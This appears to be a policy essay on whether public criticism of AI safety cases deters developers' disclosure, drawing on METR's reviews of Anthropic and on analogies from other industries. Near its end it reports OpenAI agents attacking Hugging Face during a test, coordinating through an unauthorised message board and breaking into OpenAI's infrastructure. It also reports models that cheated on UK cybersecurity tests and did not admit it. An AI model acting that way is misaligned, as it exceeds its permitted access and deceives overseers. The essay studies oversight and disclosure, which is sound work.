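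The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes much of the report's reasoning, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he praised Anthropic for volunteering many new facts, including some alarming ones, that it could have kept to itself. He quotes scores of 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for Model 2 on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. These scores are easier to check against later models than the opinions of 16 employees. His praise depended on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst facts. He also noted that Anthropic had changed how it defined some of its risk thresholds, and said he expected any leading developer to modify a threshold that a model had crossed in an apparently harmless way.

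Anthropic's claims then became more cautious. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". More cautious claims can be a sign that criticism has discouraged disclosure, but Anthropic attributed this change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. A developer worried about headlines would also have preferred to lower its risk estimate rather than raise it.

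The November system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still included a METR evaluation. Its update on alignment risk covered only changes since the previous one, according to the table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anyone measuring openness by document length could mistake such an update for a retreat from disclosure.

#### Whether length, detail and access rose or fell

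Anthropic's system cards grew from 120 pages in May 2025 to 244 in April 2026, and its full risk reports grew from just over 100 pages in February 2026 to 186 in August. The longer documents also gave more detail, including accounts of Anthropic's own mistakes, though extra length can also mean padding or make a document harder to follow.

Access went up and down instead of rising steadily.

| METR's review | Anthropic document | Non-public material METR used |
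|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage risk report | Unredacted drafts, internal test data, written answers, staff interviews |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 sabotage risk report | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Automated research section, February risk report | Private supplement, plus material from the March review |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section, August risk report | Internal version of the report only |
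| November 2026 | Automated research section, August risk report | Private version of the report and extensive other internal data |

Other evidence suggests that the narrow access in October 2026 was not a punishment for the May review. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Two weeks later METR published its review of the automated research section, for which it had seen far more material, even though it had been very critical on the same subject in May.

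Anthropic's control over the wording also varied. METR (2026) says its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was a short summary for the system card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it.

Redaction may have increased. METR called the redactions in the pilot relatively small and counted five in the Opus 4.6 report. The February risk report has a whole appendix blacked out. The heaviest redaction was in METR's own assessment of AI-accelerated research.

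British MPs have tried to obtain the evidence that Anthropic removed from the assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted version. She wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings, so it is unlikely to have withheld the evidence because it feared an unfavourable verdict.

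Overall, Anthropic disclosed more after each critical review than before it. Two facts limit what other reviewers can infer from this. First, Anthropic had committed to publishing regular reports, so people would have noticed if it stopped. Second, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026, even when it found Anthropic's argument poor. None of these reviewers told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use, and a company might react quite differently if one did.

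### The model Anthropic kept from British testers

In September 2026 Anthropic turned away an outside evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023 that tests leading models before release with the developers' voluntary cooperation. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing, although similar American organisations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced AI.

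Anthropic said little about its reasons. When it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. According to a summary of the report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the administration wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, and an official said that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. The US government had already temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June.

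Officially, the dispute ended within weeks. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that, after talks with the US, the institute would keep its early access. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models, but cautioned that such outcomes were not necessarily permanent when a country relied on someone else's technology. In her letter of 4 December, White wrote that Anthropic valued its work with the institute and looked forward to continuing it. Neither named a model that the institute had tested since September, so their statements show that cooperation is meant to continue, but not how much testing has taken place.

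Someone arguing that criticism discourages disclosure could point out that the institute had recently embarrassed developers. In July it published tests in which five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than six weeks later.

Only that timing connects the two events. The White House's request also covered OpenAI, and its stated purpose was to protect US systems. Anthropic had METR test the same model, although METR had criticised the company's safety arguments more directly than the institute had. However, the request became public more than three weeks after the launch, and the reports do not establish whether Anthropic had received it when it decided to leave the institute out. A company that wanted to avoid a critic could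 also use a government request as an excuse. Even so, the request is a documented explanation for the refusal, while it is only conjecture that Anthropic was reacting to criticism.

### Whether developers respond to adverse findings

Most outside criticism of AI models consists of test results rather than reviews of a safety case. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues examined what companies did about such results. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

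Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 per cent), Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments also did little. Forty of the 211 adverse findings were taken up in policy documents, but only one case involved binding action.

The study counts a company as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose an outside tester showed that Heron, the invented coding assistant, could put a change live through the emergency route, and its makers closed the route the next day. The study would count that as no response if they told no one about the fix, or if they announced it without mentioning the tester. The 86.0 per cent is therefore not an estimate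 of the share of hazards that remain unfixed.

The study also doesn't measure how many companies became more secretive. A company can ignore a finding and still publish a longer system card next time, or fix the problem at once and stop inviting evaluators. Anthropic's revisions after METR's reviews made its reports more accurate and informative, but rewriting a report would not by itself count as a mitigation. The worry that criticism discourages disclosure rests partly on the assumption that developers are very sensitive to public criticism, and the study does weaken that assumption. If they were that sensitive, more of them would probably have announced what they had done in response.

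### Low disclosure without a criticised safety case

Many developers publish hardly anything about safety even though no reviewer has taken apart a safety case of theirs. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

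| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that matched a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The companies may have tested many of these models privately. Bad reviews of their own safety cases are unlikely to be why they stayed silent, because they had published so little for anyone to review. They may have seen the backlash against Anthropic in May 2025 and decided to stay quiet, but the total cannot show whether they did, because it combines releases from before and after the backlash. Ordinary explanations, such as the work involved or a lack of demand from customers and regulators, would be enough to explain their silence.

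Transparency indices, which score companies against a list of things they could disclose, have a similar limitation. They can show that one company publishes less than another, or that every company's score fell in a given year, but not why. A developer's silence therefore doesn't show that criticism discouraged it from disclosing.

### A comparison that could isolate a chilling effect

Researchers cannot observe what a criticised developer would have published without the criticism, but they could estimate it by comparing developers that received a critical public review with similar developers that did not, before and after the review. In an invented example, researchers score each developer's documents against a list of 40 items, such as whether the documents give the number of trials behind each result, and both groups start at 24.

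| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly reviewed | 24 | 21 | −3 |
| Not reviewed | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1 |

Reviewed developers disclose 3 fewer items than before. Unreviewed developers disclose 2 fewer, perhaps because lawyers everywhere became more cautious after the October subpoenas, so reviewed developers would probably have dropped 2 items anyway. The estimated effect of the review is therefore a loss of 1 item. If unreviewed developers had instead gained 2 items, the estimate would be a loss of 5.

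This comparison requires similar groups, but in practice they differ. Reviewers tend to choose prominent developers or weak arguments, and either could affect later disclosure. Comparing sections of the same report would remove some of these differences, because the same company, with the same lawyers and competitors, wrote both. METR's May 2026 review covered only the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. Researchers could score how that section changed between February and August, and compare it with a section that no outsider had publicly reviewed. However, AI's role in research was changing so quickly that Anthropic would probably have rewritten the automated research section anyway.

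In a better test, a group of reviewers would examine a set of safety cases and send each developer the findings on its own case, then choose at random which reviews to publish immediately and which to hold back until the developer's next report. All the developers would get the same kind of feedback, so any average difference in what they published next would come from the publicity. Reviewers would have to exempt faults serious enough to make a model dangerous to use, because the public should hear about those at once, so the test wouldn't measure the effect of the most damaging criticism.

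Even this experiment could miss the effect Goldman predicted, in which companies that haven't been criticised disclose less because they saw another company criticised. If the unreviewed developers were also deterred, both groups would publish less, and the difference between them would understate how much criticism discourages disclosure. Researchers could check for this by also tracking developers' disclosures in the months before the first reviews appeared.

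Anthropic's reactions to METR and Mowshowitz show little about whether tone matters. Both have criticised its reports, METR formally and Mowshowitz bluntly, but they also differ in their findings, access and readers. To test the effect of tone, reviewers would need to write a courteous and a blunt version of the same findings and choose at random which one to publish.

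## What other industries show about criticism and openness

Few companies have published a safety case for an AI model, so there is little data on how criticism affects what they disclose. Outsiders have examined the safety records of factories, hospitals and airlines for decades, and some of the research covers thousands or millions of cases. The results vary widely. For example, publicity made some American workplaces safer but may have led some surgeons to turn away the patients who most needed an operation.

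How far such results apply to AI developers depends on whether the people under scrutiny could choose what to disclose, since people who can choose may avoid criticism by keeping quiet. It also depends on who takes the blame and whether outsiders would notice if they said nothing.

| Setting | Could people choose whether to disclose? | Who takes the blame? | Would outsiders notice silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
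| US workplace inspections | No, inspectors recorded violations themselves | The named employer | Employers had no way to stay silent |
| Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania | No, both states required results | The hospital and the named surgeon | Not if a surgeon refused a patient |
| Aviation incident reports | Yes | Usually an individual, such as a pilot | Rarely |
| Environmental marketing | Mostly | The company | Rarely |
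| The Nimrod aircraft's safety case | The military required a case, but not a public one | Officials, contractors and named individuals, after a crash | No |
| Large AI developers | Mostly | The company | Mainly if it used to publish or has promised to |

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines employers that break its rules. In 2009 it adopted a national policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions, $45,000 in the rest). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to study how other nearby employers reacted to the press releases.

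An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but is more likely to be reported in the newspaper. According to Johnson's 2017 working paper, OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers could hardly have arranged to stay just below it. Johnson looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres of a fined employer, and compared those near employers just above the cutoff with those near employers just below it.

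OSHA applied its rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection in groups of neighbours above the cutoff than in those below it. If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7, violations per inspection, a 73 per cent fall from the average of 2.3. Johnson based the estimate on 9,761 inspections in 481 groups of neighbours, but it is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.9 violations. He calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

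Neighbours improved only where unions were strong. In areas with few unionised workplaces, the estimated effect was almost zero, which suggests that employers were mainly worried about how their own workers would react to bad publicity.

The evidence is weaker for the employers that OSHA named. They had fewer violations at later inspections, but when Johnson leaves out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the effect shrinks by more than half and could easily be zero. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports substantial improvements at the named site too, which is more than this result supports.

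Employers reacted strongly to criticism of other employers, which makes it more plausible that AI developers would react strongly to criticism of other developers, as Goldman predicted after the backlash over Claude Opus 4. But these employers reacted by becoming safer. They could not avoid a bad press release by disclosing less, because OSHA's inspectors collected the evidence. Suppose newspapers attack a rival of Heron's makers for letting its coding assistant bypass human review in emergencies. Heron's makers would have a good reason to remove their own emergency bypass if an inspector might visit, but if outsiders knew only what the company published, it could keep the bypass and not mention it.

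AI researchers may have some of the leverage that unions gave workers in Johnson's study, since their skills are scarce and they can move to a competitor. It is unclear how many would use that leverage in response to a critical review of a safety case.

### Published results in heart surgery

In December 1990 New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992, and by the end of that year both states were publishing results for individual surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon may notice risks that the adjustment leaves out. A surgeon worried about the published figure therefore has a reason to refuse patients who seem more likely to die than the adjustment accounts for.

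In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for signs of this in the 1987 to 1994 records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They measured how ill patients were by how much hospitals had spent on them in the year before admission. For bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, this average spending fell from $4,850 in 1990 to $4,511 in 1994, while it barely changed in the other states.

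After adjustment for other differences, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7 to 5.3 per cent less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals admit as emergencies and cannot easily select, showed no such decline in severity of illness.

Among patients who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, which made the policy look successful, but Dranove and colleagues think the fall came from surgeons choosing healthier patients. They also followed heart attack patients who had already been in hospital during the previous year, whether or not they had surgery. In this sicker group, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4 per cent. They concluded that publishing the results did more harm than good in the short run, but their data covered at most four years of the policy, and they said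 the long-run benefits could be large.

#### The dispute over whether surgeons avoided sicker patients

Heart surgeons have challenged this account. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, found no compelling evidence in patient data that surgeons avoided high-risk patients. They report that several researchers have questioned the use of past hospital spending to measure illness. The measure is crude. About seven in ten of the heart attack patients in Dranove and colleagues' data had no hospital spending in the previous year, and the measure doesn't distinguish the fairly healthy patients in that group from the very ill ones.

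Clinical records from New York suggest the opposite. The number of bypass patients with at least a 7.5 per cent expected chance of dying rose by 73 per cent, from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992, while the number of low-risk patients rose by only 11.4 per cent. A British study of 25,730 bypass patients found that the share who were high-risk rose from 15.4 to 18.2 per cent after disclosure began.

However, publishing results also gives doctors a reason to record their patients as sicker than they are. In a survey of New York specialists in angioplasty, a procedure that widens a blocked artery from the inside, 88 per cent of respondents thought this was happening. Some of the recorded increase in high-risk bypass patients may therefore not be real.

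In one New York survey, 67 per cent of heart surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year because operating might affect their ratings. This is compatible with the clinical records if other surgeons accepted those patients. Less experienced surgeons were more likely to refuse, and Dranove and colleagues found that patients at teaching hospitals did not become healthier on average, so some very ill patients may have ended up with a better surgeon.

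Shahian and colleagues consider the evidence of avoidance much stronger for angioplasty. They cite a comparison of eight states, two of which published results. In those two states, heart attack patients had 19 per cent lower odds of having angioplasty and 21 per cent higher odds of dying in hospital. Patients who did have the procedure were less likely to die in those two states, so the published results again looked good. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) still lists avoidance of high-risk cases among the possible effects of publishing results.

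Shahian and colleagues' *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (2017) traces the problem to doctors' belief that the adjustments do not protect them when they accept the sickest patients. New York tried to deal with this in 2006 by leaving some of the sickest angioplasty patients out of its reports. Deaths then fell, and the cardiologist Robert Yeh told Medical Xpress (2016) that the drop suggested the policy had changed doctors' behaviour.

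#### What AI developers could avoid in the same way

Published death rates don't show which patients a surgeon refused to operate on, just as published safety results don't show which tests an AI developer decided not to run. Suppose Heron's makers disguise 60 flaws crudely and reviewers catch all of them, while a rival asks its best engineers to hide 60 flaws and reviewers catch 48. If critics compare only the scores, they penalise the rival for running the more informative test, and next year it may run an easier one. Critics can weaken this incentive by judging how hard a test was as well as its result. This would be a form of the risk adjustment that surgeons complain about, so developers would have to trust the critics' judgement.

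In 2010 the surgeons' own professional body, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, opened a voluntary public reporting scheme, which is a closer parallel to voluntary disclosure by AI developers. The society developed its own risk adjustments after hospitals complained that official figures were unfair. By mid-2017 about 60 per cent of the participants in its adult heart surgery database had enrolled. Evidently many professionals will publish results that could embarrass them, perhaps more willingly when they helped to design the measure. But the surgical teams that joined may have expected to look good, and the scheme had hundreds of potential members who could follow one another's example. If two or three AI developers stay out of a similar scheme, it could miss much of the industry.

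### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation encourages disclosure by protecting the people who disclose. After a 1974 airline crash, investigators found that parties in the aviation system were not sharing enough information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then set up a scheme for pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report hazards and mistakes confidentially. The reports go to NASA, which acts as a third party under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA passes lessons on to the FAA in periodic reports.

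A pilot who files a report in time can also avoid punishment. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's guide, explains that the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but waives the penalty. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations that don't involve a crime or an accident. A pilot who accidentally flies into restricted airspace could therefore qualify.

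NASA's scheme has received more than 1.5 million reports since it opened in April 1976, according to the aviation website Boldmethod. Some people would report even without the limited waiver, out of a sense of duty or to get a hazard fixed. The scheme offered the waiver from its first day, so we can't compare reports before and after to see how many the waiver produced.

There is still good reason to think the waiver increases the number of reports. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, by the pilots' association AOPA, pilots often file to obtain the waiver, and the FAA offers it because they may otherwise be reluctant to report. However, pilots gain most from a waiver when they think somebody has already noticed their mistake, so it may do less to encourage reports of mistakes that nobody else saw.

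This evidence is more relevant to incidents inside AI companies than to safety cases. An engineer who gives Heron access to the wrong database might report the mistake to a neutral body if reporting it protected them from punishment. But a safety case has to persuade outsiders, which it can't do if only a confidential third party reads it. The developer may also fear critics and customers far more than an official penalty.

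Anonymity would also be harder to preserve for AI developers than for pilots. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, but a report that an unreleased model had broken out of a particular kind of test might identify its developer even with the name removed. Controlled access for outside reviewers provides some of the same confidentiality, but they can still criticise the company publicly unless it holds a veto over publication.

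Aviation's exclusions suggest that any such protection should not cover serious incidents. The aviation scheme is for learning from mistakes before they cause an accident. If a developer could use the protection to avoid responsibility for a serious incident, it would have less reason to prevent one.

### Companies that keep quiet about environmental work

The closest parallel to the reviewers' worry is "greenhushing", in which a company plays down its environmental work. One common explanation is that companies fear being accused of "greenwashing", or exaggerating how green they are. Companies are mostly free to choose whether to advertise such work, and customers seldom notice when a hotel doesn't mention its recycling.

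In *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing*, Khan, Acuti and colleagues compared the online content of 300 hotels with their sustainability ratings and found that greenhushing was widespread. They also interviewed 16 marketers from service businesses, who attributed their caution to fear of greenwashing accusations and lack of confidence in their own practices. Nieto-Garcia's later summary, *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (2025), gives over-reliance on certifications as another reason.

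The interviews make a chilling effect more believable, because people responsible for disclosure said they held back for fear of criticism. But the study does not show that criticism caused the silence. Comparing websites with ratings can show that a hotel says little about its environmental work, but not whether it said more before critics accused it of greenwashing. Marketers may also find it easier to blame unfair critics than to admit that nobody thought the subject would attract guests.

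Greenhushing was especially common among the less sustainable hotels. They may have rightly expected that big environmental claims would not survive scrutiny, in which case the fear of criticism prevented exaggeration. Economists' disclosure models also predict that those with the weakest results will be the quietest, even if critics are fair. Silence from firms with strong evidence would be more worrying. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* reports that many Australian firms with carbon-neutral certification do not advertise it. But certification is only a rough sign of good practice, and silence about it can have several causes.

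Some companies have gone quiet for political reasons. CleanTechnica's *Greenhushing When Companies Don't Want to Publicize Their Climate Progress* (2025) describes pressure from the Trump administration on North American finance, and conservative critics who called a voluntary climate alliance anti-competitive collusion. A bank that keeps quiet about its climate targets under this pressure fears people who object to the targets themselves, and may not be reacting to critics who accuse it of missing them.

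AI developers can face criticism from two sides in much the same way. Some people attacked Anthropic for reporting that Claude Opus 4 might contact the police, while METR has criticised Anthropic for weak evidence. A developer that publishes less after receiving both kinds of criticism may be responding to only one of them. The greenhushing research therefore supports taking a chilling effect seriously, but it gives no estimate of the effect's size that could be applied to AI.

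The stakes also differ greatly. When a hotel deletes a page about its towels, guests usually lose little information they need. If Heron's makers delete their account of how they test it, a payment service may have to decide whether to trust Heron without knowing how often reviewers miss a harmful change.

### The Nimrod safety case

Too little criticism can also be dangerous. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had been "a lamentable job from start to finish".

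The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was full of errors and missed the most important dangers, including fire risks from a duct and a modification for in-flight refuelling. According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE and the ministry team would have found and dealt with those risks if they had taken proper care, and so prevented the crash.

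Haddon-Cave found that the work was undermined from the start by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe this have little reason to search for a defeater, and may treat the safety case as paperwork. The Review criticised this "paper safety" culture and, as Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* summarises, proposed that safety cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is home-grown, but at 186 pages it is not succinct.

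A record of safe use is evidence about an AI system's safety, especially about common failures. METR gave some weight to Claude Opus 4.6's first weeks of public use. But the Nimrod aircraft's far longer record did not rule out a rare and fatal fire, so safe use is a poor reason for AI reviewers to stop looking for faults in the safety argument.

The Nimrod safety case also shows that an independent review can exist mainly on paper. Haddon-Cave held QinetiQ, the official independent adviser, partly responsible, and the ten people his Review named included staff at QinetiQ, the ministry and BAE Systems (*RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a news report preserved by News Sniffer). Hiring an outside reviewer for Heron would give a company little protection if the reviewer accepted the logs without asking about emergencies.

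One accident cannot show how often weak review leads to disaster. Investigators look hardest at cases that end badly, and a missed fire risk is easier to recognise after a fire. The military safety case was also required rather than published voluntarily, so its failure is little evidence about whether criticism discourages disclosure. The accident does show that a gentle review can do harm. If someone reviewing an AI safety case softens a serious finding to keep the developer cooperative, the developer may go on publishing safety cases with the same fault.

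Haddon-Cave was much harsher than METR has been about any AI developer, and he named those he criticised as well as publishing 90 recommendations (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He could be blunt because the defence secretary had commissioned the inquiry after a fatal crash, and he did not need the companies he criticised to invite him back. His report cannot show whether military engineers wrote more candidly or more defensively after it was published.

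## Agreeing access and publication terms

Haddon-Cave could publish his findings whether or not BAE Systems liked them. Outside reviewers of AI safety cases can do the same if they work only from public documents, but a developer that shows them confidential evidence usually wants some control over what they publish. Reviewers should agree on the terms before they start, when they can still decline and have not yet learned anything they must keep secret.

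Reviewers should first ask the developer which decision the safety case supports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that its reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which are much stricter. If DeepMind was only trying out a method, some of their criticisms were correct but irrelevant. A written answer at the start would prevent this unfairness.

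### What to ask for

The DeepMind review ends with recommendations on what developers should give reviewers. A reviewer can turn them into a list of requests, shown here with questions for the makers of Heron, the invented coding assistant.

| Request | What it should cover | Question for Heron's makers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the case justifies a deployment, sketches a method or explores an idea | Will you let Heron write live code because of this case? |
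| Claim and scope | The top claim, with its terms defined, and the arguments and evidence under it | What counts as a "harmful change"? |
| System | The exact version, and whether the case covers the model alone or also its tools, monitors and human overseers | Does the case cover the version your engineers use today? |
| Setting | Who uses the system, for which tasks, with how much autonomy and under what oversight | Which teams use Heron, and can it reach customer data? |
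| Evaluation designs and thresholds | Prompts, tools, pass marks and the reasons for them, and any check that the model was not underperforming on purpose | Who disguised the 60 flaws, and what score would have counted as a failure? |
| Known weak points | Defeaters the developer has found, its least certain claims, and evidence that would overturn the conclusion | Which claim would you least like to defend? |
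| Conditions that end the case's validity | How long the case should hold, and which changes to the model or its use would invalidate it | Would the case survive a rule that lets small changes skip review? |

Reviewers should ask the developer to list the weak points of its case, but read the list only after deciding for themselves which parts are weakest. Barrett and colleagues recommend this order so that the list doesn't steer the reviewers.

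The conditions under which a safety case stops being valid matter because ordinary product work can bring them about. DeepMind's case depends on its model having little situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on. But situational awareness makes a model more useful, so the developer has a commercial reason to increase it.

Ideally, reviewers could also run the tests themselves, change the prompts and watch the monitors. If the developer refuses, Barrett and colleagues suggest asking for diagrams of the system, logs of typical runs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the safeguards were in use. They also want the records that engineers in other industries keep, such as a log of known hazards and a target for reducing each risk. Even learning that there is no hazard log would be useful, since the published case may not reveal that.

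The DeepMind reviewers had to fill many of these gaps themselves. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. They say closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material before spending months on it.

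The full list is a lot to request from a developer that is about to release a model, and a developer that finds it burdensome may not invite any reviewers. A reviewer with only two weeks should probably start with the claim, the version and the evaluation designs, because most objections depend on them.

### Who may redact, and why

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence out of public documents. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may need to restrict internal infrastructure layouts, details of sensitive monitors, security settings and proprietary tests. They ask developers to state that this evidence exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

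Such a reviewer can then tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had withheld and judged them on four criteria:

- the nature and scope of what Anthropic withheld
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
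- whether the hidden text was material to any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR accepted all five of Anthropic's redactions, with some reservations. It thought that one passage withheld to protect intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself.

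These criteria apply only to text that the developer has visibly redacted. Anthropic also told METR things in private that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them. Reviewers who want to comment on omissions as well as redactions should have that right written into their agreement.

A developer may also want to redact the review itself, usually because the reviewer has signed a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer then needs the right to tell readers about any redactions. In March, METR rephrased one minor criticism because it revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. METR disclosed the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

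METR set a lower standard for its May *Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, and each company approved which non-public information about itself could appear in the public one. METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies also removed several interesting supporting details that METR did not flag. Readers therefore know that METR did not consider the unflagged material highly relevant, but not how much of it was removed.

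### Who may stop publication

A publication veto is much broader than a right to redact. Anthropic could veto publication of either of METR's spring 2026 reviews of its reports for any reason. It vetoed neither and redacted nothing from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the more critical of the two. METR explained that the review process was still a pilot and said it aimed to limit developers to redactions in future. Anthropic could still veto METR's October review of its August report.

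Even a veto that developers rarely use can mislead readers. Suppose ten developers each invite a review, and three of the reviews are very critical. If two of those three developers block publication, the public sees eight reviews, and only one of them is very critical. Readers will conclude that one safety case in eight is poor, when the reviewers found three in ten.

Readers can correct for this only if they know how many reviews began. Throughout both spring reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so readers could have noticed if a veto had kept a review from being published. No company could block the *Frontier Risk Report*, but if one had withdrawn quietly, readers might never have known.

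| Engagement in 2026 | What the developer could redact | Power to stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 report, March | Sensitive information; METR reworded one minor criticism | General veto, not used |
| Review of the automated research section, May | Sensitive information; Anthropic redacted nothing | General veto, not used |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Non-public information about itself | None, but each company could leave silently |
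| Investigation at OpenAI, August | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | None described |

### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a hacking test. They coordinated through a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

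OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. They could not investigate the root causes of the attack, earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the work. For example, the investigators' private report quoted more than 100 snippets of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim in the public version. METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets.

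Critics online objected to several of these terms:

- The scope left out much of the agents' misbehaviour, and the reasons for it.
- The investigators could not run experiments on the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- The investigators had so little time that they relied on another OpenAI model to read over a thousand long transcripts, and agents running that model had taken part in the attack.
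- OpenAI's power to redact, and to decide whether to invite anyone next time, meant that nobody should call the report independent.

One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they learned that important earlier events were out of scope.

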